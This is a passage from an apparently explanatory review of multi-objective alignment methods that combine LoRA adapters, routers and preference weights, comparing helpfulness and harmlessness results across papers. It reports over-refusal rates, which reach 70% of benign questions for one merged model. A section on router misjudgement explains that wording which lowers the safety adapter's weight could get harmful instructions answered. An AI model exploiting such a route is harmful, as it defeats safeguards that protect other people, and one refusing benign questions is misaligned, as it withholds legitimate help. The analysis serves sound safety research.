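| Coding, 7B | 49.1 | 33.0 | 5.0 | 41.7 |
| Safety, 13B | 48.3 | 45.5 | 0.0 | 26.2 |
| Answer quality, 13B | 49.4 | 49.5 | 1.1 | 27.4 |
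| MOD, equal weights | 55.7 | 48.5 | 0.0 | 22.0 |
| MOD, weights 0.75, 0.10 and 0.15 | 53.0 | 44.0 | 0.6 | 45.1 |

With most of the weight on the coding model, the mixture was better at coding than any of the three models alone and produced little toxic text. At equal weights, it was worse at coding than the two models not specialised in it. A developer therefore needs to check capabilities at the chosen weights, as with a merged model. Generating each token also requires running all three models, which have 33 billion parameters in total.

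### Mixtures of LoRA experts

A cheaper option is to run the base model once and mix the adapters' outputs inside each layer. Researchers call the adapters in such a system experts. With the constant $\alpha/r$ absorbed into $B$, the layer computes

$$h = W_0x + \sum_i \omega_i B_iA_ix,$$

where $\omega_i$ is the weight of expert $i$. If these weights are fixed, we can take $x$ outside the sum:

$$h = \Big(W_0 + \sum_i \omega_i\,\Delta W_i\Big)x.$$

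A mixture of LoRA experts with fixed mixing weights is equivalent to a rewarded soup, which adds the weighted updates to the base weights, but it runs more slowly. This remains true if each layer has its own fixed mixing weights. Any improvement over merging must therefore come from mixing weights that depend on the input or from additional experts.

In the toy layer from the section on interference, input-dependent weights separate harmless requests from dangerous ones by a wider margin than fixed weights. Any request for instructions gets +1 from the helpfulness update and −3 from the safety update, with another −3 if the subject is dangerous. Under plain addition, even a recipe request scores −2, so the model refuses it. Suppose a router gives the helpfulness adapter 0.88 and the safety adapter 0.12 when a request looks harmless, and swaps these weights when it looks dangerous. The recipe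 request then scores +0.52 and the bomb request −5.16, so the model answers the first and refuses the second. Fixed weights of 0.8 and 0.2 lead to the same decisions, but the scores are only +0.2 and −0.4.

### LoRAMoE: one router for one balance

In *LoRAMoE*, Dou, Zhou and colleagues (2023) train the experts and the router together. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on millions of instruction examples, it got better at most tasks but worse at answering factual questions from memory, and they wanted to prevent that loss. LoRAMoE puts six rank-4 adapters beside each linear layer in the feed-forward blocks. A router multiplies the layer's input by a small matrix and applies a softmax, which gives six positive weights that add up to 1.

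Without a balancing penalty, such a router tends to give most of the weight to the same few experts. Dou and colleagues add a penalty meant to reserve three experts mainly for factual questions and three for other tasks, while balancing the load within each group. It multiplies an expert's weight by 1.1 if its group matches the training example and by 0.9 if it doesn't, then penalises differences between the products. As written, this seems to favour the wrong group, because the products are equal when a matching expert's weight is 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82, times that of a non-matching one.

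The penalty nonetheless improved most scores:

| Test | Base model | Full fine-tuning | Single LoRA | LoRAMoE without penalty | LoRAMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (facts) | 52.2 | 51.1 | 47.8 | 55.3 | 58.1 |
| TriviaQA, filtered | 33.5 | 21.6 | 33.4 | 38.5 | 35.4 |
| RTE (whether one text implies another) | 52.7 | 88.1 | 77.3 | 80.9 | 87.4 |

The filtered version of TriviaQA appears to leave out questions that overlap with the training data. The penalty lowered the score on this version, so some of the penalty's benefit on factual questions may come from memorizing training examples. Even without the penalty, LoRAMoE did better than a single adapter on all three tests. LoRAMoE's six experts have more parameters than one adapter of the same rank, which could explain part of the gain.

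None of these tests measures the trade-off between helpfulness and safety. LoRAMoE also has no input for a user's preference, since its router learns whatever balance is in the training data. Changing that balance means retraining the experts and the router, so LoRAMoE is a form of joint training that uses several adapters.

### HoE: experts and routers for many preferences

*Multi-Objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to changing preferences. Their system, HoE, has separate adapters, routers trained for particular preferences, and a rule for combining them to suit a user.

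The adapters usually come from existing single-objective models. HoE subtracts the base weights from each model's weights and compresses the difference with an SVD, which turns a full fine-tune into an adapter. For a mathematics model, an earlier version of the paper, *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2025), deletes the smallest 40% of the weight changes, keeps the 128 strongest directions and multiplies the result by 1.9. This adapter raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's accuracy on grade-school problems from about 26% to about 68%. But the paper chose the factor of 1.9 by comparing test results for different values, so the 68% figure is probably a little high.

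The 2026 version uses a compression method that accounts for the layer's typical inputs, because a plain SVD lost noticeable accuracy. Li and colleagues found a rank of 256 sufficient, which makes the adapter 16 times as large as one of rank 16. Compressing a full fine-tune therefore requires much larger adapters than people usually train directly.

HoE next creates adapters for intermediate preferences, such as equal weight on helpfulness and harmlessness. It merges the single-objective updates with methods that reduce interference, then compresses the result again. This requires no training. With a merged adapter between the helpfulness and harmlessness adapters, changing the preference moves the weights along two straight segments that meet at the merged adapter, instead of along a single line.

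Each router is a single linear layer that reads the same input as the adapters and outputs their weights. HoE freezes the adapters and trains each router with PPO for one preference. For this it uses Tchebycheff scalarization, which maximises the worst weighted result instead of the weighted sum:

$$\max_\theta\ \min_i\ \mu_i\big(R_i(\theta)-z_i\big).$$

Here $z_i$ is a target score for objective $i$, usually set at or above what the model can reach. TARA, the method that gives every rank-1 direction its own weight, minimises a smoothed version of the same criterion. Switching abruptly between objectives makes reinforcement learning unstable, so HoE gives each objective a training weight proportional to $\exp(\mu_i(z_i-R_i))$.

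This example uses the invented scores from the first section, with targets of 9 for helpfulness and 8 for harmlessness and equal preference weights. Model A, at (9, 2), meets the helpfulness target but misses the harmlessness target by 6, so about 95% of the training weight goes to harmlessness. Model B, at (7, 6), misses both targets by 2, so each objective gets half. In practice, HoE adjusts the weights gradually over many batches, and an objective that keeps lagging gets a growing share of the training.

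The Tchebycheff criterion also changes what a preference weight means. When two objectives are in balance, their shortfalls are inversely proportional to their weights, so a user who weights helpfulness at 0.75 and harmlessness at 0.25 accepts a harmlessness shortfall three times as large as the helpfulness shortfall. Joint training on a weighted sum with the same weights generally has a different optimal model. Li and colleagues report that weighted-sum training often drifted to the edges of the Pareto front or collapsed, whereas Tchebycheff training stayed stable.

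For a new user, HoE selects the adapters and routers whose preferences are closest to the user's and weights them to match the user's preference exactly. Suppose the user wants 5/9 helpfulness, 3/9 harmlessness and 1/9 humour. HoE can give a weight of 2/9 to the helpfulness adapter, 3/9 to an adapter merged for all three objectives equally, and 4/9 to a router trained for equal helpfulness and harmlessness. The router then converts its share into adapter weights that depend on the input.

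Choosing the nearest experts doesn't always work as described. With experts at helpfulness weights of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the two nearest to a user at 0.45 are 0.5 and 0.75. No weighted average of those gives 0.45, so the rule would need to be to take the nearest expert on each side.

### How HoE compares with other methods

On seven pairs of objectives, mostly with Llama-2-7B, Li and colleagues report that HoE's Pareto front was above those of rewarded soups and MOD everywhere and came close to that of joint training with PPO. They call joint training the theoretical upper bound, but they ran it at only a few preferences because of the compute it required. HoE also beat RiC, a method that puts the user's preference in the prompt, on five of the seven pairs. For helpfulness and harmlessness, RiC was slightly better at some preferences. They suggest that RiC's online training handles strong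 conflicts better, which would favor training on both objectives together when they conflict.

The results on unfamiliar prompts are less favourable to HoE. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of prompts that none of the methods had trained on, and combined the scores of the relevant reward models:

| Method | Helpful and harmless, Psoups | Helpful and harmless, HelpSteer2 | Harmless and humorous, Psoups | Harmless and humorous, HelpSteer2 |
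|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.91 | 0.63 | −0.07 | −0.04 |
| Rewarded soups | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| RiC | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| MOD | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| PAD | 1.25 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 1.02 |
| HoE | 1.02 | 0.66 | 1.79 | 1.58 |

HoE scores far higher than the other methods when humour is one of the objectives. For helpfulness and harmlessness on HelpSteer2, it barely improves on the base model and does worse than rewarded soups and MOD. PAD, which uses extra models to guide each token, has the best score for that pair on both sets.

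Even HoE's large leads over rewarded soups and MOD may not come from its way of combining adapters. When a user cares about only one objective, both of those methods run only the specialist for that objective, so all three should score about the same. In the 2025 version by Li and colleagues, however, rewarded soups scored 0.88, MOD 0.94 and HoE 3.05 for helpfulness alone on Psoups. They state that all three methods used the same models, but a gap this large suggests that HoE started from much better specialists. These entries are blank in the 2026 version.

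### What the routers contribute

HoE's ablations are more informative because they compare versions of one system. Four adapters without a router have fixed weights for each preference, so by the argument above this version is the same as a merged model. Adding routers then measures the value of weights that depend on the input:

| Version | Helpful and harmless, Psoups | Helpful and harmless, HelpSteer2 | Harmless and humorous, Psoups | Harmless and humorous, HelpSteer2 |
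|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 adapters, 1 router | 0.97 | 0.64 | 1.58 | 1.26 |
| 4 adapters, no router | 1.01 | 0.65 | 1.70 | 1.48 |
| 4 adapters, 1 router | 1.02 | 0.66 | 1.79 | 1.58 |
| 4 adapters, 3 routers | 1.05 | 0.69 | 1.86 | 1.64 |

Three routers added only 0.04 on each set of prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness, compared with 0.16 for harmlessness and humour. With one router, including the fourth adapter, which was merged for all three objectives equally, added more than going from no router to one. The small gain for helpfulness and harmlessness is disappointing for routing, because deciding when to be helpful and when to be careful seems like the task that most needs input-dependent weights. However, average reward scores may not reflect better decisions on a small number of borderline requests.

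Li and colleagues give an example of a router changing the adapter weights within one answer. A user asks what to say to a friend whose heavy makeup makes her look like a clown. With the helpfulness adapter alone, the model suggests telling her so. With roughly equal weights on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, it suggests telling her that she looks beautiful without makeup. In the layer they examined, the router gave the helpfulness adapter most of the weight at the start of the sentence and gave the other two more weight towards the end.

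### The cost of keeping adapters separate

Li and colleagues also compare costs for Llama-2-7B with three objectives. Training times are for four A100 GPUs:

| Method | Training from scratch | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 3 runs of 42 hours | 1.0 |
| MOD | 3 runs of 42 hours | 3.1 |
| Joint training with PPO | 5 runs of 42 hours | 1.0 |
| MODPO | 5 runs of 17 hours | 1.0 |
| RiC | 7 runs of 13 hours | 1.0 |
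| HoE | 3 runs of 42 hours and 2 of 3.2 hours | 1.2 |

If the specialists already exist, HoE only has to train its routers, which takes about six hours. Training HoE from scratch takes 132 hours, compared with 91 for RiC and 85 for MODPO. Li and colleagues say HoE requires significantly less training than MODPO, but their figures support this only when a developer can reuse existing models.

MOD takes longer per answer as the number of objectives grows because it runs a separate pass through the network for each specialist. If the specialists are LoRA adapters on one base model, the passes can share a batch, which should reduce the delay but not the total computation. HoE runs the base model once, but a developer can't merge its adapters into the base weights because their proportions change with every input. Keeping the adapters separate allows requests from users with different preferences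 to share a batch.

### When a router misjudges a request

A router adds a new way for safety to fail. In the toy layer, if the router misclassifies the bomb request as harmless and gives the safety adapter a weight of only 0.12, the request gets +0.16 and the model answers it. Fixed weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would have led to a refusal. The opposite error gives the recipe request −2.52, a firmer refusal than plain addition produces. The safety adapter is unchanged in both cases, so someone trying to get harmful instructions only needs wording that makes the router give it less weight, not a way to defeat its training.

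There is a little evidence that routers make such mistakes. Li and colleagues tested several methods on an over-refusal benchmark that mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that look dangerous. The benchmark measures how often a model resists the harmful requests and how often it answers the harmless ones. LoRAMoE did poorly on both measures, though it did well on summaries and mathematics in the same experiment. Li and colleagues attribute the poor results to its router, which they say failed to separate real attacks from less harmful prompts. HoE did better on both measures.

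These results appear only on a scale where the base model is 0% and the matching specialist is 100%, so the actual refusal rates are unknown. The comparison also favours HoE, whose router was trained specifically for equal helpfulness and safety, while LoRAMoE's router had to balance four tasks. Low scores alone don't prove that the router was at fault, because the experts could also have learned poor behaviour. Measuring the weight the router gives the safety adapter on harmful and harmless prompts would test that explanation directly.

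Training may not prevent these errors, because a router is trained on average reward across its training prompts, and failing on a rare kind of attack barely lowers that average. A developer could set a minimum weight for the safety adapter that the router can't override. In the toy layer, with a minimum of 0.2, the model would refuse the bomb request even when the router misroutes it, and would still answer the recipe request when the router routes it correctly. A real model would probably need a higher minimum, which would make it refuse more harmless requests.

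## Personalized soups: merging adapters to fit one user's preferences

With personalized soups, the user picks a few preferences from a menu and gets a model merged from the matching adapters, whereas a router sets how much each adapter contributes to each request. *Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested this with six preferences, compared the merged models with a single model trained on every combination, and had both GPT-4 and people judge the answers.

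### Six preferences and eight kinds of user

The preferences form three opposed pairs:

| Dimension | First preference | Second preference |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | An elementary school student can easily understand the answer | Only a PhD student in the field can understand it |
| Informativeness | Concise and to the point | Very informative, with all the background |
| Style | Friendly and funny | Unfriendly |

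A user takes one preference from each row, which gives $2\times2\times2=8$ combinations.

Jang and colleagues started with Tulu-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions. For 10,000 prompts, the larger Tulu-30B wrote pairs of responses aimed at one preference, and GPT-4 chose the response that fitted it better. Jang and colleagues trained the reward models on these choices, and also trained them to rank a fitting response above a neutral one and a neutral one above a bad one. They then ran PPO once per preference, using LoRA for both the reward models and the language models. To serve a user, they merge the three matching adapters with mixing weights that add up to 1, as in a rewarded soup.

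Their joint baseline is a single model, also trained with LoRA and PPO. The user's three preferences go into the prompt, a reward model scores the response on each, and the reward is the average of the three scores. Training covers all eight combinations of preferences, so the model learns to adjust its answers to the preferences in the prompt.

The study is better evidence about combining many objectives than about combining opposed ones. Although its preferences come in opposed pairs, each soup combines only one adapter from each pair, because no user asks for an answer that is both friendly and unfriendly. The preferences that do get combined, such as "concise" and "friendly", are mostly compatible. Helpfulness and safety adapters, by contrast, conflict, and every user needs both.

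### Two judges, two verdicts

Jang and colleagues compared six methods in pairs on 50 open-ended prompts. For each pair of responses, the judge picked a winner or called a tie on each of the user's three preferences. A win scored 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, and the response with the higher total won the comparison. A method's win rate is the share of comparisons it won, excluding ties.

These are the average win rates against the other five methods:

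| Method | GPT-4 as judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu-7B, unchanged | 44.04% | 42.36% |
| Ordinary RLHF for general quality | 43.57% | 46.71% |
| Tulu-7B with the preferences in the prompt | 51.68% | 44.74% |
| Supervised training on preferred answers | 52.99% | 52.20% |
| Prompted joint training | 52.49% | 58.70% |
| Personalized soups | 55.23% | 55.29% |

GPT-4 ranked the soups first, while the 24 crowdworkers ranked joint training first. In direct comparisons of the two methods, GPT-4 preferred the soups 174 times and joint training 154 times, with 72 ties. The crowdworkers preferred joint training 86 times and the soups 67 times, with 87 ties.

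Both leads could be due to chance. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least as large as GPT-4's would turn up more than a quarter of the time, and one as large as the crowdworkers' about one time in seven. The uncertainty is greater than these figures suggest, because the eight combinations reuse the same prompts. GPT-4's lead also depends heavily on the combination of expert, concise and unfriendly answers, where it preferred the soups by 25 to 10. Without that combination, the soups lead by only 149 to 144. The crowdworkers slightly preferred the other method on the same combination, by 10 to 7.

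GPT-4 and the human judges may also have been measuring different things. GPT-4 supplied the labels for the reward models, so its judgments partly reflect how well each method learned GPT-4's preferences. People called a tie in 36% of comparisons and GPT-4 in 18%, though the human ties include cases where both answers were bad. Crowdworkers may also struggle to tell whether only a PhD student could follow an answer.

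The human averages are also somewhat unreliable, because some of them don't match the raw counts in the paper's appendix. Recomputing from those counts gives 57.2% for joint training and 54.2% for the soups, so joint training still ranks higher. But supervised training rises to 57.5%, about level with joint training. This simpler method trains one model on the answers that GPT-4 preferred, without reinforcement learning.

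The scoring rule covers only the three preferences, so it doesn't measure whether an answer is correct. When asked if a banana is a fruit or a herb, the soup for elementary, concise and friendly answers replied in part: "Don't be a herhang goiter, just eat the banana!" A reply like this can still win on all three criteria.

To check whether personalizing made the model less helpful in general, Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4 which responses were better overall. Ordinary RLHF did best, although it had the lowest average on the personal preferences. The soups and joint training stayed close to the unchanged Tulu-7B, so the personalized models were about as helpful as before but missed the improvement from ordinary RLHF. Putting the preferences in the prompt without training made general helpfulness clearly worse. Newer models follow style instructions much better than Tulu-7B did, so prompting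 would probably compete better today.

### What happens as the menu grows

Separate adapters should have their biggest advantage when the menu is long. With $d$ pairs of preferences, a developer trains $2d$ adapters, while the number of combinations is $2^d$. Three pairs need 6 adapters for 8 combinations, and ten pairs need 20 adapters for 1,024. (Jang and colleagues give the growth as $O(n)$ against $O(2^n)$ for $n$ preferences. With preferences in pairs, the number of combinations is $2^{n/2}$, which is still exponential.)

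They tested this by adding two styles, sassy and sarcastic, which raised the number of combinations to $2\times2\times4=16$. The soups needed only two new adapters, whereas the joint model had to be retrained on all 16 combinations. The soups won 59.06% of the decided comparisons, a clearer lead than before and from twice as many comparisons. However, GPT-4 was the only judge, and human judges had reached the opposite result from GPT-4 in the first experiment.

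The argument about training compute also assumes that a joint model has to be trained on every combination. The joint baseline is still a single model trained in one PPO run, while the soups took six runs for three preference pairs. Jang and colleagues limited training to one pass over the 10,000 prompts. If each prompt was paired with only one combination for the joint model, that model had about a sixth of the soups' total training, and going from 8 to 16 combinations halved its training on each. That alone could explain why it fell further behind.

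Later work suggests that a joint model can handle combinations it has never seen. In *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) wrote preferences as system messages, the instructions a developer places before the conversation. They trained Mistral 7B on 197,000 of these, then tested it with 921 new ones. Human judges rated its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 66.4% of comparisons. They didn't compare it with merged adapters, and part of its success comes from training on answers written by a strong model, GPT-4 Turbo.

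He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, made a direct comparison. They trained one rank-64 LoRA adapter for a Llama model with PPO and put numerical preference weights in the prompt. Training used eleven settings, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. These are the hypervolumes (larger is better):

| Objectives | One steerable model | Rewarded soups | Separate joint runs at five fixed weights |
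|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness and helpfulness | 10.22 | 8.91 | 9.05 |
| Humour and helpfulness | 14.18 | 6.10 | 6.77 |

The steerable model also showed no obvious loss on four sets of weights it hadn't trained on. But with two objectives, these weights lie between ones used in training, so they are much easier to handle than a new combination of ten preferences. According to He and colleagues, one training run takes about as much compute as ordinary RLHF for a single objective. So the exponential growth in compute applies to training on every combination, which joint training doesn't seem to require. Separate adapters are still easier to extend with a new preference.

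### Learning the weights from a user's choices

Jang and colleagues let users choose preferences from a fixed list. Two studies from 2026 instead work out the mixing weights from a user's choices between pairs of answers. The method of Shen and colleagues, whose caption adapters came up in the section on rewarded soups, applies the Bradley–Terry model, so the user prefers answer A to answer B with probability

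$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{w^\top d}{\tau}\right),$$

where $d$ lists the differences between the two answers' rewards (rescaled so that the largest is 1 or −1), $w$ contains the user's preference weights, and $\tau$ measures how erratic the choices are. Suppose A is better on conciseness and equally worse on detail, so $d=(1,-1)$. A user with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and $\tau=0.2$ would choose A 88% of the time. Working backwards from the actual choices gives a range of plausible weights, and the average of that range supplies the mixing weights.

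Shen and colleagues tried this on libraries of 29 LoRA adapters for radiology summaries, 21 for image captions and 16 for stories, with language models simulating the users. After 100 choices, the personalized merges won 91.7%, 77.1% and 64.3% of decided comparisons against an equal merge of the whole library. The equal merge may be a weak baseline because they average the LoRA factors rather than the updates themselves, which in the largest library reduces the weight of each adapter's own update from 1/29 to 1/841.

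Merging did worse than training a separate model for each user with DPO on the same 100 choices, winning only 37.9%, 7.9% and 36.1% of comparisons. With 500 choices, the merges won 57.6% of comparisons on radiology summaries and 49.0% on stories, but only 16.0% on captions. Merging avoids a training run for each user, but the results are much worse on some tasks.

Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) used personalized soups as a baseline in *Spectral Souping*. They trained rank-100 LoRA adapters for Gemma 3 models and mixed the adapters' next-token scores, much as multi-objective decoding does. They learned the mixing weights from the user's choices by logistic regression. Their method outperformed personalized soups even when they tuned the soups' mixing weights. They attribute the gain to the space in which they combine the adapters, but it may also come from allowing negative weights,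 which permit more combinations than a weighted average.

Averaged over five simulated users per task, the method reached 83% of the performance of running RLHF separately for each user on general assistance, 88% on writing image prompts and 72% on sleep coaching. Performance dropped sharply with fewer than 7 of the 30 adapters for general assistance, 5 of the 32 for image prompts and 13 of the 15 for sleep coaching. A small set of adapters may therefore be enough for some tasks, while others need nearly all of them.

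Matching users to each other takes fewer resources. *MTA* (2025) starts a new user's model by merging the adapters of the two most similar existing users, weighted by similarity. However, *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that borrowing the most similar user's reward model was only marginally better than no personalization.

### Weights a user shouldn't control

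A developer can safely let users set their own style weights, because a preference for curt answers harms nobody and an answer halfway between curt and chatty is still a good answer. A dangerous answer, however, can harm other people, so the user's wishes alone don't determine how much weight safety should get. A model halfway between answering and refusing may also answer dangerous requests half the time. Jang and colleagues tested ordinary prompts, about bananas or a Swiss holiday, so their results provide little evidence about either problem.

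Style training can still affect safety. Dong and colleagues took a reward model with good safety and reasoning scores and trained it further on individual users' preferences, including the data from Jang and colleagues. It got better at predicting those users' choices but substantially worse at recognising safe and well-reasoned answers, with losses as large as 20% across their experiments. These results are for reward models. Training on real users' preferences might also do less damage, because the users in the Jang dataset disagree about virtually every pair of answers by design. But a merged model could lose some safety even if its user never changes a safety setting.

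If safety is just another item on the menu, its weight also shrinks as the user picks more items. An equal merge with three style adapters gives the safety adapter 25%, and with ten it gives 9%. As with the minimum weight suggested for routers, a developer can instead reserve a fixed share $\lambda_s$ for the safety update and let the user's preference weights $\mu_i$ divide the rest:

$$W=W_0+\lambda_s\,\Delta W_s+(1-\lambda_s)\sum_i\mu_i\,\Delta W_i.$$

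The user's weights should be non-negative and add up to 1, even when a method learns them from the user's choices. Otherwise, a user who always picks the more compliant answer would train the system to drop the safety adapter. The system could even subtract the adapter if negative weights are allowed, as in Chow and colleagues' method.

Jointly trained models also need a minimum harmlessness weight. He and colleagues include a harmlessness weight of zero in their settings, and their training penalises large gaps in either direction between the average rewards and the user's weights. At a weight of zero, training can therefore push the harmlessness score down if it is too high for that weight. Adjusting the weight within a safer range can be useful. In an example from *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026), a model trained with a harmlessness weight of 0.8 flatly refused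 a request for sexual content. With a weight of 0.5, it still declined to write anything explicit but offered a romantic scene instead.

Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Safety Alignment*, train one model to follow safety rules written in its system prompt, and restrict who can change those rules. Only authorised people, such as safety experts at a games company, may propose rules, and the provider reviews and edits them first. Ordinary users get a version with the approved rules built in and can't access the adjustable model. In one example, the rules for a games company allow blood and dead bodies but not severed limbs. Written rules like these can draw distinctions that a single safety weight can't, such as allowing the fictional robbery from the first section while forbidding help with a real one.

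Zhang and colleagues also score each answer by multiplying its helpfulness, from 0 to 1, by +1 if it follows the safety rules and −1 if it breaks them. A refusal scores 0, so a helpful answer that breaks the rules scores below a refusal. This suits safety better than counting wins across criteria, as Jang and colleagues do. If safety were one of three criteria, a dangerous answer could win under their rule by being friendlier and more concise.

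Reserving a share of the merge for the safety adapter fixes its weight but doesn't guarantee how the merged model will behave, so a developer still has to test the merged models. The amount of training grows linearly with the number of preferences, but the number of models to test grows exponentially. With ten pairs of preferences, choosing one from each pair gives 1,024 possible merges, even before users adjust the proportions.

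## Separate training against joint training on helpfulness and harmlessness

A developer choosing between merging adapters and training one model on everything needs to know how the two compare under equal conditions. Three studies come fairly close to such a comparison for helpfulness and harmlessness. Liang and colleagues probably used full fine-tuning, and Yang and colleagues certainly did. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters for both approaches in *Multi-Value Alignment for LLMs via Value Decorrelation and Extrapolation*.

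### What a fair comparison requires

Separate and joint training should start from the same model and use the same data and algorithm. PPO and DPO can produce very different models from the same objectives, so if one run uses PPO and the other DPO, we can't tell whether a difference in scores comes from merging or from the algorithm.

Separate and joint training should also get similar compute, although what counts as similar depends on how many balances between helpfulness and harmlessness the developer wants. If the developer wants only one, a joint run over all the data takes about as much compute as two specialist runs over half the data each. Covering a range of balances still takes two specialist runs, while joint training with fixed weights needs a separate run for each balance.

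A fair comparison requires similar tuning effort for both methods, which is easy to overlook. If a developer tries twenty mixing weights for the separate adapters and keeps the best, the joint model should get a similar search over data proportions or reward weights. Adding two updates at full strength can also move the weights further than either training run did, and the extra distance alone may raise reward scores, so the developer should try scaling up the joint update too, by multiplying it by a constant. With LoRA, the joint adapter should have as high a rank as the merged update.

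Comparing one model from each method isn't enough to show which method is better. Suppose merging produces model B from the invented table in the first section, which scores 7 for helpfulness and 6 for harmlessness, and joint training produces model D, which scores 4 and 8. Neither model is better on both measures, and with different weights each method might have reached the other's scores. *Merge and Guide* (2025) argues that most merging research aims for a single model with several skills, which works when tasks interfere only weakly. Helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict, so the paper favors comparing whole fronts. The tests should also measure over-refusal.

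The three studies meet these conditions to different degrees:

| | Liang and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they trained | Probably full models | Full models | Rank-64 LoRA adapters |
| Same base model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same algorithm | No, PPO and DPO | Yes, DPO | Yes, DPO |
| Training compute | 1 to 31 hours per method | Roughly equal, before tuning | More for joint training, which needs a run per balance |
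| Whole fronts | No | No | Yes |
| Over-refusal | Yes, on ordinary factual questions | Yes | No |

### Preference Vector and Safe-RLHF

Liang and colleagues call their method Preference Vector. They start from a model $\theta_0$ that has learned to follow instructions, and train four versions of it with DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF data. Two versions learn the normal helpfulness and harmlessness labels. The other two learn from the same pairs with the preferred and rejected responses swapped, which makes them unhelpful and harmful. Subtracting each bad model from its good counterpart gives one vector per objective, and the final model adds both vectors to the starting weights:

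$$\phi_H=\theta_{H+}-\theta_{H-},\qquad \phi_S=\theta_{S+}-\theta_{S-},\qquad \theta=\theta_0+\eta_H\phi_H+\eta_S\phi_S.$$

Anything the good and bad models both learn, such as the style of the dataset, should cancel in the subtraction. The strengths $\eta_H$ and $\eta_S$ are mixing weights that both default to 1 and needn't add up to 1. The low DPO learning rate of $10^{-6}$ also suggests that these were full fine-tunes.

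The main joint baseline is Safe-RLHF, the method of Dai and colleagues that maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on harm. It solves

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\nu\ge 0}\ \big[-J_R(\theta)+\nu\,J_C(\theta)\big],$$

where $J_R$ is the average helpfulness reward and $J_C$ is the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit. The multiplier $\nu$ rises while the model is too harmful and falls once it is within the limit. There are two other joint baselines, both based on DPO. BFPO combines the two labels into one ranking, and the safe-first baseline prefers the more helpful response only if both are safe.

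These are the scores from the Safe RLHF project's reward and cost models, with helpfulness first and harmlessness second (higher is better for both):

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups (PPO) | 0.456 / 4.757 | 1.814 / 5.573 | −1.805 / 2.900 |
| Safe-RLHF (PPO, joint) | 0.936 / 5.041 | 1.577 / 5.444 | −3.688 / 1.692 |
| BFPO (DPO, joint) | 1.010 / −1.582 | 0.739 / −1.594 | 0.445 / −1.517 |
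| Safe-first (DPO, joint) | 0.893 / −0.168 | 0.718 / −0.445 | 0.381 / −0.472 |
| Preference Vector (DPO) | 1.385 / 3.585 | 2.003 / 3.250 | 1.342 / 2.465 |

Rewarded soups and Safe-RLHF are the fairest pair to compare here because both use PPO. Soups scored higher on both objectives for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and lower on both for Llama-3.2-3B. GPT-4o's grades matched this ranking only for Mistral-7B. GPT-4o rated soups higher on both objectives for Llama-3.2-3B, and for Llama-3.1-8B it rated Safe-RLHF slightly more helpful and soups slightly more harmless. On Mistral-7B, however, both PPO methods had negative helpfulness scores while every DPO method had a positive one, so the PPO training itself seems to have gone badly.

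The soups also used more compute, 31 hours on eight H100 GPUs for Llama-3.1-8B compared with 19 for Safe-RLHF. But they always used equal mixing weights, and other weights might have worked better. Safe-RLHF may have needed tuning as well. Its harmlessness score of 5.444 corresponds to an average cost far below zero, so unless the limit was very strict, the multiplier should have fallen and let training give up some harmlessness for more helpfulness. Most of the results come from single runs, so small differences are weak evidence.

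Preference Vector was more helpful than soups on all three models and less harmless on all three, according to both the reward models and GPT-4o. It therefore sits at a different balance, and without fronts we can't say which method is better. People judged the answers in a similar way. For each of 100 questions, more than three volunteers with a background in machine learning ranked four methods:

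| Method | Training time, Llama-3.1-8B | Benign questions refused | Human win rate, helpfulness | Human win rate, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 31 hours | 18.9% | 38.4% | 58.6% |
| Safe-RLHF | 19 hours | 21.2% | 31.8% | 55.0% |
| BFPO | 1 hour | 6.5% | 52.3% | 34.1% |
| Safe-first | 1 hour | 6.7% | not tested | not tested |
| Preference Vector | 4 hours | 10.1% | 77.5% | 52.2% |

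The refusal rates come from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 mostly innocuous factual questions, so refusing a fifth of them is a serious fault. Preference Vector refused fewer than either PPO method but more than the two joint DPO methods. It also refused more often on the other base models, with rates of 16.4% for Llama-3.2-3B and 26.3% for Mistral-7B.

Preference Vector looks strongest when compared with joint DPO. It beat the safe-first baseline on both objectives for all three models, whether scored by reward models or by GPT-4o. Adding the two ordinary DPO updates, without the label-swapped models, also did so on the reward-model scores (1.454 and 1.265 on Llama-3.1-8B). However, the safe-first rule discards much of the helpfulness data, and Liang and colleagues didn't test the simplest joint method, DPO on both sets of labels at once.

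The merged model has also moved much further from its starting point. On Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine similarity is about −0.7 between the normal and swapped updates and 0.396 between the helpfulness and harmlessness vectors. If all four runs moved the weights equally far, each vector is about 1.8 times as long as a single update, and their sum is about three times as long. Tripling the safe-first update would be an easy control and might close part of the gap. The test of label swapping has the same problem. Adding the full vectors beat adding only the normal updates on every model, but the full vectors are also longer.

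Combining PPO models at greater strength led to many more refusals. On Llama-3.1-8B, the soup, which averaged two PPO models, refused 18.9% of the benign questions. The PPO version of Preference Vector, which added full-strength vectors, refused 70% (see the first section). Its harmlessness score was only 0.35 higher than the soup's, so most of the extra caution evidently did little to make the model more harmless.

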